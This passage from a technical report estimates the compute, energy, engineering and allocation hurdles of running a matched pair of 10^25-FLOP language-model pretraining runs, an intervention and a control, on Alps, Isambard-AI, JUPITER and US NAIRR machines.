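The Apertus 1.5 log also shows that the all-in rate may be optimistic. The 70-billion-parameter model processed about 2 trillion tokens in its main stages, at roughly 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Those stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours, so they averaged 0.61 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, a fifth below the all-in rate, even though the log excludes idle time. Part of the loss came from starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. Training also slowed in the later stages, from 713 tokens per second per GPU in the first stage to 428 in the third. At the average rate for the main stages, a lower-target pair would need 33 million GPU-hours before any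 of the extras.

### Energy

Both Apertus teams estimated energy by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed draw of 560 watts per GH200 module, which is below the 660-watt cap on Alps. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the report on the first Apertus models, arrived at 5 GWh for pretraining the larger one. For a full pair at the lower target:

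- Running rate: 18 million × 0.56 kilowatt-hours ≈ 10 GWh
- All-in rate: 26.3 million × 0.56 kilowatt-hours ≈ 15 GWh

The higher figure is roughly the yearly electricity use of 5,500 British homes. It may overstate what the modules consume, because a chip waiting for a restart draws less than 560 watts. But it leaves out cooling, storage and most of the network. Isambard-AI's 5-megawatt limit amounts to 920 watts per GPU for everything on the site, so the total there could not exceed about 24 GWh. The 36-million-hour project would use around 20 GWh at the module, and a pair at the upper target would use 100 to 150 GWh.

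At 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, 15 GWh would cost just under £4 million, about an eighth of the pair's full cost on Isambard-AI. Emissions are unlikely to be a deciding factor either, since Alps runs on hydropower and Isambard-AI on renewable electricity.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table's base case is two full runs of 10^25 FLOP at the all-in rate and $2.95 per GPU-hour, which takes 26 million GPU-hours and costs $78 million. Each row changes one assumption. The exchange rates are $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

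| Change to the base case | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10^26 FLOP | 263 million | $780 million | 10 |
| Two branches from an existing checkpoint | 2.6 million | $8 million | 0.1 |
| JUPITER's cost to its owners instead of rent | 26 million | $14 million | 0.2 |
| Project overhead in proportion to Apertus 1.5 | 118 million | $350 million | 4.5 |
| Amazon's on-demand price | 26 million | $181 million | 2.3 |
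| Isambard-AI's cost to its owner instead of rent | 26 million | $42 million | 0.5 |
| One run that splits near the end | 14 million | $43 million | 0.55 |
| Running rate, with no lost time | 18 million | $53 million | 0.7 |
| Project overhead from the itemised budget | 36 million | $106 million | 1.4 |
| Training rate of Apertus 1.5 | 33 million | $97 million | 1.25 |
| 26 percent speed-up from 8-bit training | 21 million | $62 million | 0.8 |

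The team chooses the size of the runs and the design of the pair, and each changes the cost tenfold. Better engineering has much less effect. Even with no lost time and the full gain from 8-bit training, a pair at the upper target would need 142 million GPU-hours, or three years on the whole of Isambard-AI.

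## Keeping two matched runs going on a shared machine

A team with enough GPU-hours for two matched runs still has to keep both going for months. The GPUs in each run exchange results at every step, so one crashed node stops thousands of them and one slow node delays them all. During those months, the operators upgrade the machine's software, and other scientists use the same network and storage. Comparing two runs adds another difficulty, because any unplanned difference between them could be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

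### Faults in the Apertus run

Coles and colleagues report that when the Apertus team moved from tests to production on up to 4,096 GPUs, speed varied widely between runs with identical settings, and jobs restarted often. Most of these problems came from drivers, the operating system, the network and storage rather than the model.

CSCS engineers timed the standard exchanges between GPUs and found that performance fell at large node counts. Working with the machine's suppliers, they traced this to a library that sent short control messages in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so the messages were delayed whenever the network was congested. A correction to the library moved the messages to the proper class and reduced the delays. Mismatched versions of two other pieces of network software had also made exchanges unstable and restarts slow, until the team settled on one tested combination.

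Nodes crashed during long jobs because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, an error that appears only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment. Calls from the GPU driver could trigger it. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still lacked it. The engineers built the fix into Nvidia's driver instead, which they could install on the nodes much sooner than a new kernel.

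Some jobs ran out of GPU memory, on different nodes each time. A GH200 combines its processor and GPU memory into one pool. Linux caches recently read files in spare memory, and on these modules it sometimes put them in GPU memory, where a defect prevented it from clearing them when training needed the space. The engineers emptied these caches before each job and used a node only if at least 90 percent of its GPU memory was available. The caches could still refill during a long job until a later driver version fixed the problem.

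Other jobs crashed while starting, occasionally at small sizes and almost always at large ones. An Nvidia library that compiles GPU code at start-up sometimes failed, and one failure was enough to end the job. If each GPU had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a 32-GPU job would start successfully 97 percent of the time, and a 4,096-GPU job less than 2 percent of the time. A team could easily miss such a fault in small pilot runs. The engineers put a corrected library into the job's container (the software package it brings with it), and a later Nvidia release made this workaround unnecessary.

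Once these faults were fixed, training speed varied mainly because other users' jobs slowed the shared storage. The team moved its training text, about 63 terabytes, from hard disks to solid-state storage and sent checkpoints to the hard disks, which handle large continuous writes well. It also spread large files across many storage servers. The uneven speed returned when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model, which processes text almost ten times as fast per GPU.

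Most of these fixes should carry over to Isambard-AI. JUPITER has a different network, so a team there could reuse the memory and driver fixes but would have to find the network faults itself. Even an experienced team needs a start-up period. In the Apertus 1.5 project, Xu and colleagues spent the first weeks tuning the software again. Throughput on 1,024 GPUs then fell about tenfold, but only after a restart from a checkpoint. CSCS engineers traced this to a limit in the network software, and diagnostic work from the first Apertus run helped them solve it faster.

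### Checkpoints and chained jobs

A job that fails resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats whatever training it had done since. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. The Young-Daly formula gives the interval that keeps the total loss lowest:

**interval ≈ √(2 × time lost per checkpoint × average time between failures)**

The Apertus team lost a few seconds per checkpoint and expected a failure every few hours. With 10 seconds and 4 hours (14,400 seconds), the formula gives:

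**√(2 × 10 × 14,400) ≈ 540 seconds, or 9 minutes**

At that interval, saving takes 1.9 percent of the time, and repeated work takes another 1.9 percent, since a failure erases half an interval of work on average. The team also used the formula but saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so its inputs must have been somewhat different. With the inputs above, a 24-minute interval would raise the total loss from 3.7 to 5.6 percent. A team can therefore be far from the ideal interval without losing much more time.

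Saving in the background matters more. Apertus kept training while it wrote each checkpoint and slowed only slightly. If training stopped for five minutes at each save, the best interval between checkpoints would be 49 minutes, and about 20 percent of the run's time would be lost. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's machines, assumes five minutes for saving and another five for restarting, yet still finds that jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs spent around 90 percent of their time on useful work. By the same formula, that corresponds to a failure about every 18 hours, so those clusters probably failed less often than Alps did in 2025.

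Restarting a job can take much more time than redoing the work lost since the last checkpoint. The main stages of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took 734 hours on 2,048 GPUs. Xu and colleagues logged this as 101 jobs, averaging about seven hours each. Start-up, checkpoints and stalls took up roughly 30 percent of the time, or more than two hours per job. A team that wants to save GPU-hours should therefore work on faster restarts before it adjusts the checkpoint interval.

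Shared machines limit how long a job can run, and CSCS raised the limit to 48 hours for Apertus. Each job queued the next one, and a scheduler setting allowed only one to run at a time. The scheduler signaled each job a few minutes before its limit so that it could save a checkpoint and exit cleanly. At 48 hours per job, an arm that lasts 134 days would need at least 67 jobs, even if nothing failed.

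The number of GPUs can also change between jobs, because CSCS staff move nodes between user groups by manually relabelling and reconfiguring them. They gave Apertus extra nodes to meet its release date and kept it running on fewer nodes when urgent work took most of the machine. During Apertus 1.5, one outside project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and training continued only on nights and weekends.

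### Scaling beyond 4,096 GPUs

The Apertus team combined many small data exchanges into fewer large ones and divided the model's layers more finely so that GPUs spent less time waiting for each other. These changes helped the training run keep about 80 percent of its per-GPU speed at 4,096 GPUs.

Published tests have used more than 4,096 GPUs, but apparently no completed training run has. The table includes two American exascale machines, Frontier and Aurora. Their users usually count each GPU as two because it contains two separate processors, but the counts here are of whole GPUs.

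| Work | Machine | GPUs | Speed per GPU kept | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Alps | 4,096 | 80%, compared with 32 GPUs | Full training run |
| *Democratizing AI*, 60 billion | Alps | 6,144 | 76.5%, compared with 1,024 | Short test |
| *Democratizing AI*, largest test | Frontier | 16,384 | 53.5%, compared with 256 | Short test |
| Vooturi and colleagues, 220 billion | Aurora | 6,144 | about 90%, compared with 192 | Short test |
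| Vooturi and colleagues, 7 billion | Aurora | 1,536 | not applicable | Full training run |

The largest documented test was run on Frontier and is described in *Democratizing AI* (2025). Efficiency fell from 79 percent on 8,192 GPUs to 53.5 percent on 16,384, so doubling the GPUs raised total speed by only about a third. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss, with efficiency at 90 percent. Both teams gave the machine more work as they added GPUs, which is easier than dividing a fixed amount of work among more GPUs, as Apertus did on Alps. The Aurora result therefore doesn't show that Aurora scales better than Alps.

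The completed run on Aurora trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/300 of the lower target. Apertus still appears to be the largest completed language-model run on a public research machine, by both number of GPUs and total computation.

Less has been published about runs on the other two GH200 machines. On Isambard-AI, Tice and colleagues used 256 GPUs for their alignment experiments. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which pretrained on historical text, also used time there. No published language-model run on the machine seems to have used thousands of GPUs. On JUPITER and older Jülich systems, *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained small reference models on hundreds of GPUs. The runs on Hopper chips mostly reached 320 to 395 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, or 32 to 40 percent of the dense 16-bit peak. That is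 at least as good as Apertus, which supports using the Apertus running rate for JUPITER.

Larger jobs on JUPITER may lose some of that speed. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) imitated training jobs by sending real data across the network and replacing the calculations with timed pauses. Efficiency on JUPITER dropped to around 75 percent for some large jobs that the scheduler had spread over 17 or 18 sections of the network, but was noticeably higher when the same kind of job ran within three sections. JUPITER was still finishing its build-up phase in September 2026, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), so a team that starts there soon can expect more software changes than on an older machine.

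### How long each arm lasts

On 4,096 GPUs, one run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

- At the running rate: 10^25 ÷ (1.12 × 10^18 × 4,096 × 24) ≈ 91 days
- At the all-in rate: 10^25 ÷ (0.76 × 10^18 × 4,096 × 24) ≈ 134 days

It would take about 100 days if 90 percent of the time were spent on useful work, as on Meta's clusters, and 167 days at the average speed of the main Apertus 1.5 stages.

Preparation adds to the time a campaign takes. The core of the first Apertus campaign lasted about eight months, from data preparation to release, and pretraining both models took from March to early August 2025. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and work for the Gordon Bell prize, an annual award for large scientific computations, competed for time on the machine. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* reports that two projects run on JUPITER received Gordon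 Bell nominations, so that machine faces the same competition.

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 4,096 GPUs would take 2.5 to 3.7 years, most of the working life of these chips. Finishing one in a year would take 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, even with no further loss of efficiency. If a job on 4,096 GPUs fails every four hours, one on 15,000 would fail about every 65 minutes, and with 15-minute restarts it would spend about a fifth of its time restarting. No public machine has a record of finishing a language-model run under such conditions, so the upper target is an engineering risk as well as expensive.

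### What can differ between the arms

Small differences in arithmetic are unavoidable over several months. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. New drivers, new libraries and a different number of GPUs can all change the order. These differences grow during training, and the two models diverge much as they would with different random seeds. This adds noise, but a team that has measured the variation between seeds has already allowed for roughly that much.

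Faults that push one arm in a consistent direction are more dangerous. Several incidents in the two Apertus projects would have ruined a comparison if they had affected only one arm:

- The first attempt at the smaller Apertus 1.5 model left out high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across personal directories, and the launch scripts found only some of them. The model's results on text got worse, and the team discarded the run.
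- Near the end of training the larger model, some of the smaller datasets ran out, which shifted the mixture of text and raised the loss slightly.
- The software that converted Apertus 1.5 models for evaluation dropped a setting for how the model tracks word positions. The converted models scored worse than the originals.
- The first Apertus team removed a delayed calculation from its training software because it was destabilising large runs. Had one arm finished before this correction and the other started after it, the second would have had an unfair advantage.

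Running out of data is a particular risk for a filtering experiment, because the filtered arm would run out first unless the team planned in advance how to repeat its data.

A team can safely change the number of GPUs partway through a run if it keeps the batch size the same and preserves the optimiser's saved state. When Xu and colleagues moved to more nodes, the automatic method for redistributing this state failed at that scale, so they did it by hand.

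Smaller studies have already used stricter matching. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) trained image models of the human brain on JUPITER, using 64 to 256 GPUs depending on model size. All of its runs used the same container and batch size. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) ran on free cloud chips in sessions of at most about eleven hours, so its runs had to survive frequent interruptions. Each restart restored the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the data position and the random-number generator's state. The study tested this by comparing resumed runs with uninterrupted ones. When it added a second type of chip partway through, it published a rule that both arms of any comparison must use the same type. It also fixed in advance how it would test whether the two chips gave equivalent results.

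### Running the arms in turn, together or alternately

Running one arm after the other on 4,096 GPUs takes six to nine months in total. The team can apply what it learns from the first arm to the second, which harms a controlled experiment. The centre may also upgrade its software between the two arms. During Apertus 1.5, CSCS upgraded the operating system and the GPU driver, first on a small test group and then across the cluster.

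Running both arms at once on 2,048 GPUs each takes about six to nine months, roughly as long as running them one after the other on 4,096. Either way, they occupy three-quarters of Isambard-AI or 38 percent of the GH200s in Alps. Each GPU should be slightly more efficient when the arms run at once, because each job is smaller, and an upgrade then reaches both arms at nearly the same point in training. Giving each arm 4,096 GPUs would shorten the pair to three to four and a half months, but would require 8,192 GPUs, more than Isambard-AI has.

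Matched runs may slow each other down if they run at the same time, though probably not by much. Raffi and colleagues ran many imitation training jobs side by side. On Alps, jobs that divided the model the way Apertus did showed no significant slowdown. On JUPITER, similar jobs on 224 GPUs lost about 15 percent of their speed on average, but only 5 percent when the researchers placed them in blocks of four nodes per network switch. Mixture-of-experts jobs may slow down more. On Leonardo, an Italian machine with older chips, they had an average slowdown of 65 percent at around 1,000 GPUs when the scheduler scattered them widely. These delays cost money but don't bias the comparison, because a slower job still performs the same training steps.

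The strongest reason to run the arms together is that a project may not get all the time it planned for. Xu and colleagues trained the larger Apertus 1.5 model on only half the intended tokens because the next Apertus project needed the nodes. If the arms run one after the other, a cut like that could leave one finished model with no control. Two arms at the same point in training could both lower their learning rates early and still finish as a valid pair, trained on fewer tokens.

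A team could also alternate the arms on the same 4,096 GPUs, with up to two days for one and then two days for the other. Since time limits force a restart every 48 hours anyway, alternating would add few interruptions. Both arms would use the same hardware and nearly the same software throughout, and neither would ever be more than about two days ahead. No large run seems to have tried this, so the team should test it in a pilot pair. For either method, these are the conditions to control:

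| What can differ | Freeze before the start | Log in both arms | Repeat when something changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and libraries | One container for both arms, including its network software | The container's digital fingerprint for every job | A short stretch of training with the old and new versions |
| Driver and operating system | Upgrade dates, agreed with the centre | Versions on every node | The same short stretch, in both arms |
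| Number of GPUs | Batch size and the way the model is divided | Nodes used by each job | A test of the optimiser's state after redistribution |
| Training text | A complete file list, the order and the planned repetitions | The text used at every step | All steps since the last checkpoint before an error |
| Restarts | One procedure, with rules for when staff may intervene | Every failure, rollback and manual change | A comparison of resumed and uninterrupted training |
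| Evaluation | The conversion and test software | All settings in the converted models | Every test on both models |

The checks take little compute. For a model like the larger Apertus, 250 steps on 4,096 GPUs use about 1,600 GPU-hours, less than 0.01% of the GPU-hours for a pair of runs. Freezing the software completely would be harder. A centre can't leave a security flaw unpatched for nine months, so the team needs to plan for upgrades as well as ask the centre to postpone them. Xu and colleagues moved some network software into their own container, which made the job less sensitive to changes on the machine but gave them more software to maintain.

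### The people it takes

Neither centre has published how many staff hours a run like Apertus takes, but the project's author lists give a rough idea. Coles and colleagues include 12 people from CSCS, three from HPE, which built Alps, and one from Nvidia. The Apertus 1.5 report names 14 contributors from CSCS in addition to its core team of 23. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, credits "a large team at CSCS" with building and maintaining the platform.

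Many of these people also had other duties, and a matched pair of pretraining runs needs no image or audio features. A reasonable plan might be to have ten researchers and engineers working mainly on the pair, with about a dozen specialists at the centre available when something breaks. A dozen would be about a third of Bristol's staff of roughly 35.

Someone also has to watch the runs at night. If a job on 4,096 GPUs stalls for eight hours before anyone notices, it wastes about 33,000 GPU-hours, or £40,000 at Isambard-AI's full cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes four or five full-time staff. On the salary assumed earlier, that costs about £400,000 a year, as much as ten such stalls. Automatic restarts and alarms can replace much of the night shift, but a person still has to diagnose a new driver fault or decide whether a correction to one arm must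 also go into the other.

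## What present allocation rules allow

A full pair at the lower target needs 18 to 26 million GPU-hours. None of the four systems has an open call that would give one project that much, and most calls limit a project to a tenth of that or less. The awards that come closest cover between a third and two-thirds of a pair. All of them went to teams building general-purpose language models, and most were made outside the ordinary calls.

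### Isambard-AI

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs the calls for applications to use Isambard-AI with the government's science department. That was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when the machine opened and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). A separate government unit, Sovereign AI, allocates time to start-ups.

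| Route | Most GPU-hours per award | Time to use them | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium UK companies |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million | not specified | UK AI start-ups |
| AI open access call | 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Universities, companies and public bodies |

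Gateway and Rapid Access suit newcomers and small tests. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a Gateway project that has used over 90 percent of its hours can request 50 percent more. Even the resulting total of 15,000 hours would not cover one of the training runs by Tice and colleagues.

The open call is the only British route for large academic projects. The 2026 round, which closed in July, had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours for all winners combined, according to *AI open access call*. A pair would need two to three times that budget. One award of the maximum size would cover 5 to 8 percent of a pair, although the maximum is higher than the 1 million GPU-hours per award in an earlier call, *AIRR compute opportunity*.

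At the all-in rate, 1.4 million GPU-hours provide about 10^24 FLOP. That would train two 8-billion-parameter models, one per arm, each on 11 trillion tokens and using about 20 times the computation of the largest Hubble models. The same GPU-hours might instead cover two branches from the Apertus checkpoint, which need 1.2 to 1.8 million GPU-hours depending on how much time the team loses. The Apertus branches are the only experiment near the lower target that a British university could fit into a single award.

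Awards depend partly on chance. Each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, and the proposals are sorted by score into three tiers. UKRI allocates hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until the hours run out. It draws lots within a tier when there are too few hours for every proposal. Staff from UKRI and BIST make the final decision.

The criteria only partly suit a pretraining experiment. Reviewers look for ambition, and for evidence that the team has used GPUs before and can't make progress without more of them. A team with good small pairs could easily supply that evidence. But reviewers also look for a match with the government's priorities, which are fusion, materials, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". A study of how training text shapes a model's behaviour would have to fit under "AI for scientific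 discovery", as work on new algorithms or AI-driven data production.

UKRI doesn't limit the number of applications from one organisation, so a consortium could try to combine several awards. But a pair of runs would need 13 to 19 awards of the largest size, and the 2026 budget had room for five. Choosing proposals by lot makes this harder, because a pair is useless if only half of it is funded. If five proposals each had an even chance, all five would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

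The open call also limits how fast a winner can use its hours. UKRI sets usage quotas over the life of a project to keep access predictable for everyone. Spread evenly over a year, 1.4 million GPU-hours would keep 160 GPUs busy, but a job on 4,096 GPUs would use them up in two weeks. A team planning a large job would have to negotiate an exception before starting the job.

Companies, but not universities, face one more condition because free computing time counts as a subsidy. In a small company's industrial research project, the compute may make up at most 70 percent of the total cost, and the company has to fund the rest.

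Start-ups can get up to 1 million GPU-hours through Sovereign AI, which is less than the open call offers, and the latest round has closed. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists trust and assurance among the focus areas, so a safety company with a pretraining experiment might qualify. It would still have to show a "scaling pathway" and strategic relevance to Britain.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already run pretraining experiments on the machine. The University of Bristol describes two of them. One, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred corrupted documents were enough to compromise a model. The other was apparently the study by Tice and colleagues. The university doesn't say how many hours the institute had or how it got them, but the institute's record makes it the most obvious British sponsor for a pair.

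Government sponsorship would matter because UKRI and BIST can pause any open-call project to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. The department could therefore free much of the machine for a pair of runs under terms its users have already accepted. An outside team has no published way to request this. A pair admitted through the open call could itself be paused, though this would do little scientific harm if both runs stopped at the same point.

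Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, so spare hours are unlikely to help, and a pair of experiments would have to displace other projects. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* promises further access routes for larger projects but gives no sizes or dates.

### How Germany and the EU divide JUPITER

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, provided half of JUPITER's funding. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided a quarter each through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, according to the Helmholtz Association. When the agreement was signed, Scientific Computing World reported that EuroHPC JU and Germany would manage access jointly and in proportion. If access is divided in the same proportion as funding, each side controls around 105 million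 GPU-hours a year, and a pair would take 17 to 25 percent of one side's share.

In Germany, the ordinary routes to computing time at Jülich are mostly for principal investigators at German universities and research institutions, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Apply for computing time*. According to Helmholtz, the Gauss Centre's 2025 AI competition was open to companies as well as research groups and aimed to develop new generative models. Its roughly 15 million GPU-hours would not have been enough to complete a pair, even if a single winner had received them all.

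EuroHPC JU has more access routes, and their allocations differ greatly in size. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) lists the autumn 2025 limits used in the table. EuroHPC JU counts most computing time in node-hours, and each node in the GPU machines has four GPUs.

| Route | Most per award | In GPU-hours | Duration | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | 90,000 node-hours | 360,000 | 6 months | 1 month |
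| Regular Access, on JUPITER | 220,000 node-hours | 880,000 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Large Scale Access, for industry | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 2.4 million | up to 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Extreme Scale Access | 3 million node-hours | 12 million | 12 months | 6 months |

AI for Science is one of the least useful routes for a pair, although it explicitly covers large language models and is open to all scientific users. Its awards last only six months. The available systems are LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, but not JUPITER (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The largest award would cover 1 or 2 percent of a pair.

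Companies get much more through Large Scale Access, a route offered by the EU's AI Factories, which are support centres built around these machines. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation* reproduces a newer version of the terms, with a ceiling of 4.6 million GPU-hours on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5. No project could use all of that, because users there can have at most 339,000 GPU-hours a month. At that rate the full award would take nearly 14 months, and awards end after 12. The monthly limit equals about 460 GPUs in constant use, and a single run of 10^25 FLOP on them would take more than two years even at the running rate. High demand had also closed MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI to new allocations.

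The industrial routes are also limited collectively, to 30 percent of EuroHPC JU's share of access time (Adra, 2025). On JUPITER that would be about 31 million GPU-hours a year, so a pair led by a company would use most of the time available there to all AI companies in Europe combined.

Extreme Scale Access is the only ordinary call in this comparison with a maximum award of the same order of magnitude as the experiment requires. Its 12 million GPU-hours would cover 46 to 67 percent of a full pair of runs. A single run that splits near the end needs 10 to 14 million, which the award would cover if the team lost less time than the Apertus team expects to lose. The call includes JUPITER and is open to all fields of science, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*.

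It is unclear whether EuroHPC JU would ever grant 12 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, because the 3-million-node-hour ceiling applies to the call as a whole and individual machines can have much lower ones. In Regular Access, the general ceiling was 1.8 million node-hours, but JUPITER's was 220,000. That whole call had only 527,040 node-hours on JUPITER to distribute, or 1 percent of the machine's year. The largest JUPITER award with a published size seems to be the EuroLLM project's 2 million GPU-hours from 2026, reported in University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*.

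In 2024, the EuroLingua-GPT project received 8.8 million H100 hours on MareNostrum 5 for one year through an Extreme Scale call, according to idw. That is about three-quarters of the general ceiling and a third to a half of what a pair would need. At the all-in rate, it would yield 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the larger Apertus model once. Reviewers have therefore approved an academic training project of that size, though its purpose was to produce multilingual models for Europe.

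Scientific and technical experts judge Extreme Scale proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality and efficiency of the plan. IT4Innovations advises applicants to explain why a regular award would not be enough and to show that their software is ready. Readiness may be hard to show for JUPITER, because EuroHPC JU listed the machine's GPU partition as unavailable for development projects in spring 2026. A team could tune its software on Alps or Isambard-AI, but those machines would not reproduce JUPITER's network faults.

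The efficiency criterion could also count against a control run. A reviewer used to simulations may see a second, nearly identical run as a waste of computing hours, so the proposal would have to explain why the first run can't be interpreted without it.

Timing is the last obstacle. EuroHPC JU's 2026 deadlines were 27 April and 19 October. If it keeps to that calendar, a team that starts writing its proposal now could apply in April 2027 and begin in the autumn.

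A pair would be an exceptionally large request. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports that 145 million node-hours have been awarded to 2,334 projects since the end of 2021, an average of 62,000 each. A pair needs 4.5 to 6.6 million node-hours, or 70 to 110 times the average.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's largest recent allocation for training a model came from a competition. In February 2026, the European Commission and EuroHPC JU launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge to select one project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The winner would receive up to 2.5 percent of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, on one or more machines (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

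The organisers gave no figure in GPU-hours, but a rough one follows from the number of chips. EuroHPC JU had 30,324 GPUs running in January 2026 and expected 27,104 more soon, mainly from JUPITER. For a year:

**(30,324 + 27,104) × 8,760 × 0.025 ≈ 12.6 million GPU-hours**

Without the new chips it would be 6.6 million. If all the hours are on GH200s, the higher figure covers 48 to 70 percent of a pair. At the all-in rate it yields 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Europe has therefore in effect offered one company-led team enough time for one run at the lower target.

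This is a small allocation for a 400-billion-parameter model. If every parameter were active for every token, the formula gives only 4 trillion tokens, or 10 per parameter, compared with more than 200 for the larger Apertus model. A mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters could train on 40 trillion tokens, which may be why the organisers encourage such designs.

The terms exclude nearly everyone who would want to run a controlled experiment. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company must lead, and applicants must be established in the EU, be under EU control, have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, and have expertise in every official EU language. Universities may join only as partners. The goal is a model that outperforms the best existing systems, and using half the allocated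 hours on a control would make that harder.

In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of the competition (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Another team might later use EUROPA's model as a published control for its own intervention run. The competition's terms require open weights and an open architecture, but repeating the training run also requires the training text in its original order, which the team would have to persuade the consortium to keep and release.

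Competitions of this kind have grown quickly. The four start-ups that won the previous one shared 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. If they split the time equally, each got 2 million hours, about a sixth of the new prize.

EuroHPC JU now also makes "strategic" awards, apparently separate from its ordinary calls. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours this way. That is again about half of what a pair of runs needs, but it is spread over LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Leonardo's chips are a generation older than JUPITER's, and LUMI's come from a different manufacturer, AMD. A team could not combine the four machines for a single run, and training the two arms on different machines would introduce the kind of difference that a control is supposed to remove.

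### The Swiss AI Initiative's share of Alps

Switzerland is the only one of the four cases in which a research group has a standing share of a machine large enough for frontier-scale work. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, set up the Swiss AI Initiative in late 2023 to train large open models on Alps. Because ETH Zurich also runs CSCS, which controls the machine's hours, the initiative and the centre could agree on a multi-year programme, and the researchers did not have to compete in each call.

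In 2025 the two institutes said the initiative had access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, about a fifth of what Alps can supply. If that still holds, one year's share would cover a pair at the running rate, or three-quarters of a pair at the all-in rate. But the initiative divides its hours among many projects, from medical models to robotics, and a pair would leave nothing for the other projects.

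The largest documented allocation to one project is the 9 million GPU-hours that CSCS gave Apertus 1.5. At the running rate, that is enough for almost exactly one run of 10^25 FLOP, or a third to a half of what a pair of runs would need.

The initiative could give one project 26 million hours over two years without exceeding any published limit, but its own priorities constrain it. The Apertus team plans regular releases for public administration, research and industry, and each must be finished before the nodes are needed for the next. That schedule halved the planned training text for the larger Apertus 1.5 model. A pair competing with those releases would need an advocate inside the initiative and protection from a similar cut.

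CSCS holds ordinary calls for proposals, with scientific review, for users from all fields, but an outside team without a partner at ETH Zurich or EPFL is unlikely to get anything close to the Apertus allocation. The practical route for such a team is to join the initiative, which would also give it access to people who know how to keep a 4,096-GPU run going on Alps.

### NAIRR and the Department of Energy's programmes

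The American NAIRR pilot has the most welcoming rules but the fewest resources to allocate. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes four kinds of project: start-up projects for teams with little computing of their own, research projects, courses, and close partnerships with particular providers. Proposals are less than three pages long. US-based researchers can apply at any time, at least two reviewers read each proposal, and decisions take no more than three months.

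Pretraining experiments fit well with the pilot's priorities, which include the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and the creation of open models and datasets. American applicants can therefore describe such work as AI research, whereas British applicants have to present it as a contribution to scientific discovery.

After peer review, a committee with a member from every provider matches the chosen projects to machines. It can change both the machine and the number of hours. For most projects a smaller award means a smaller study, but a pair of runs that lost half its hours would lose its control run unless the team had planned shorter versions of both.

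Atkins and colleagues mention no maximum award, and the practical limit is the computing capacity providers have. The best-documented pretraining award is the NAIRR grant behind the Hubble models, which used 200,000 hours on older A100 chips. That would be about 1 percent of the hours needed for a pair if an A100 hour equaled a GH200 hour, but the A100 is slower, so the true share is smaller. Running nothing else, the five Hopper machines on NAIRR's 2025 list would together need 18 to 27 months to complete a pair.

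In September 2026 the National Science Foundation established an Operations Center to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. According to NSF, the center will gradually take over suitable functions from the pilot. The center should make it easier to apply, but it adds no chips for a pair.

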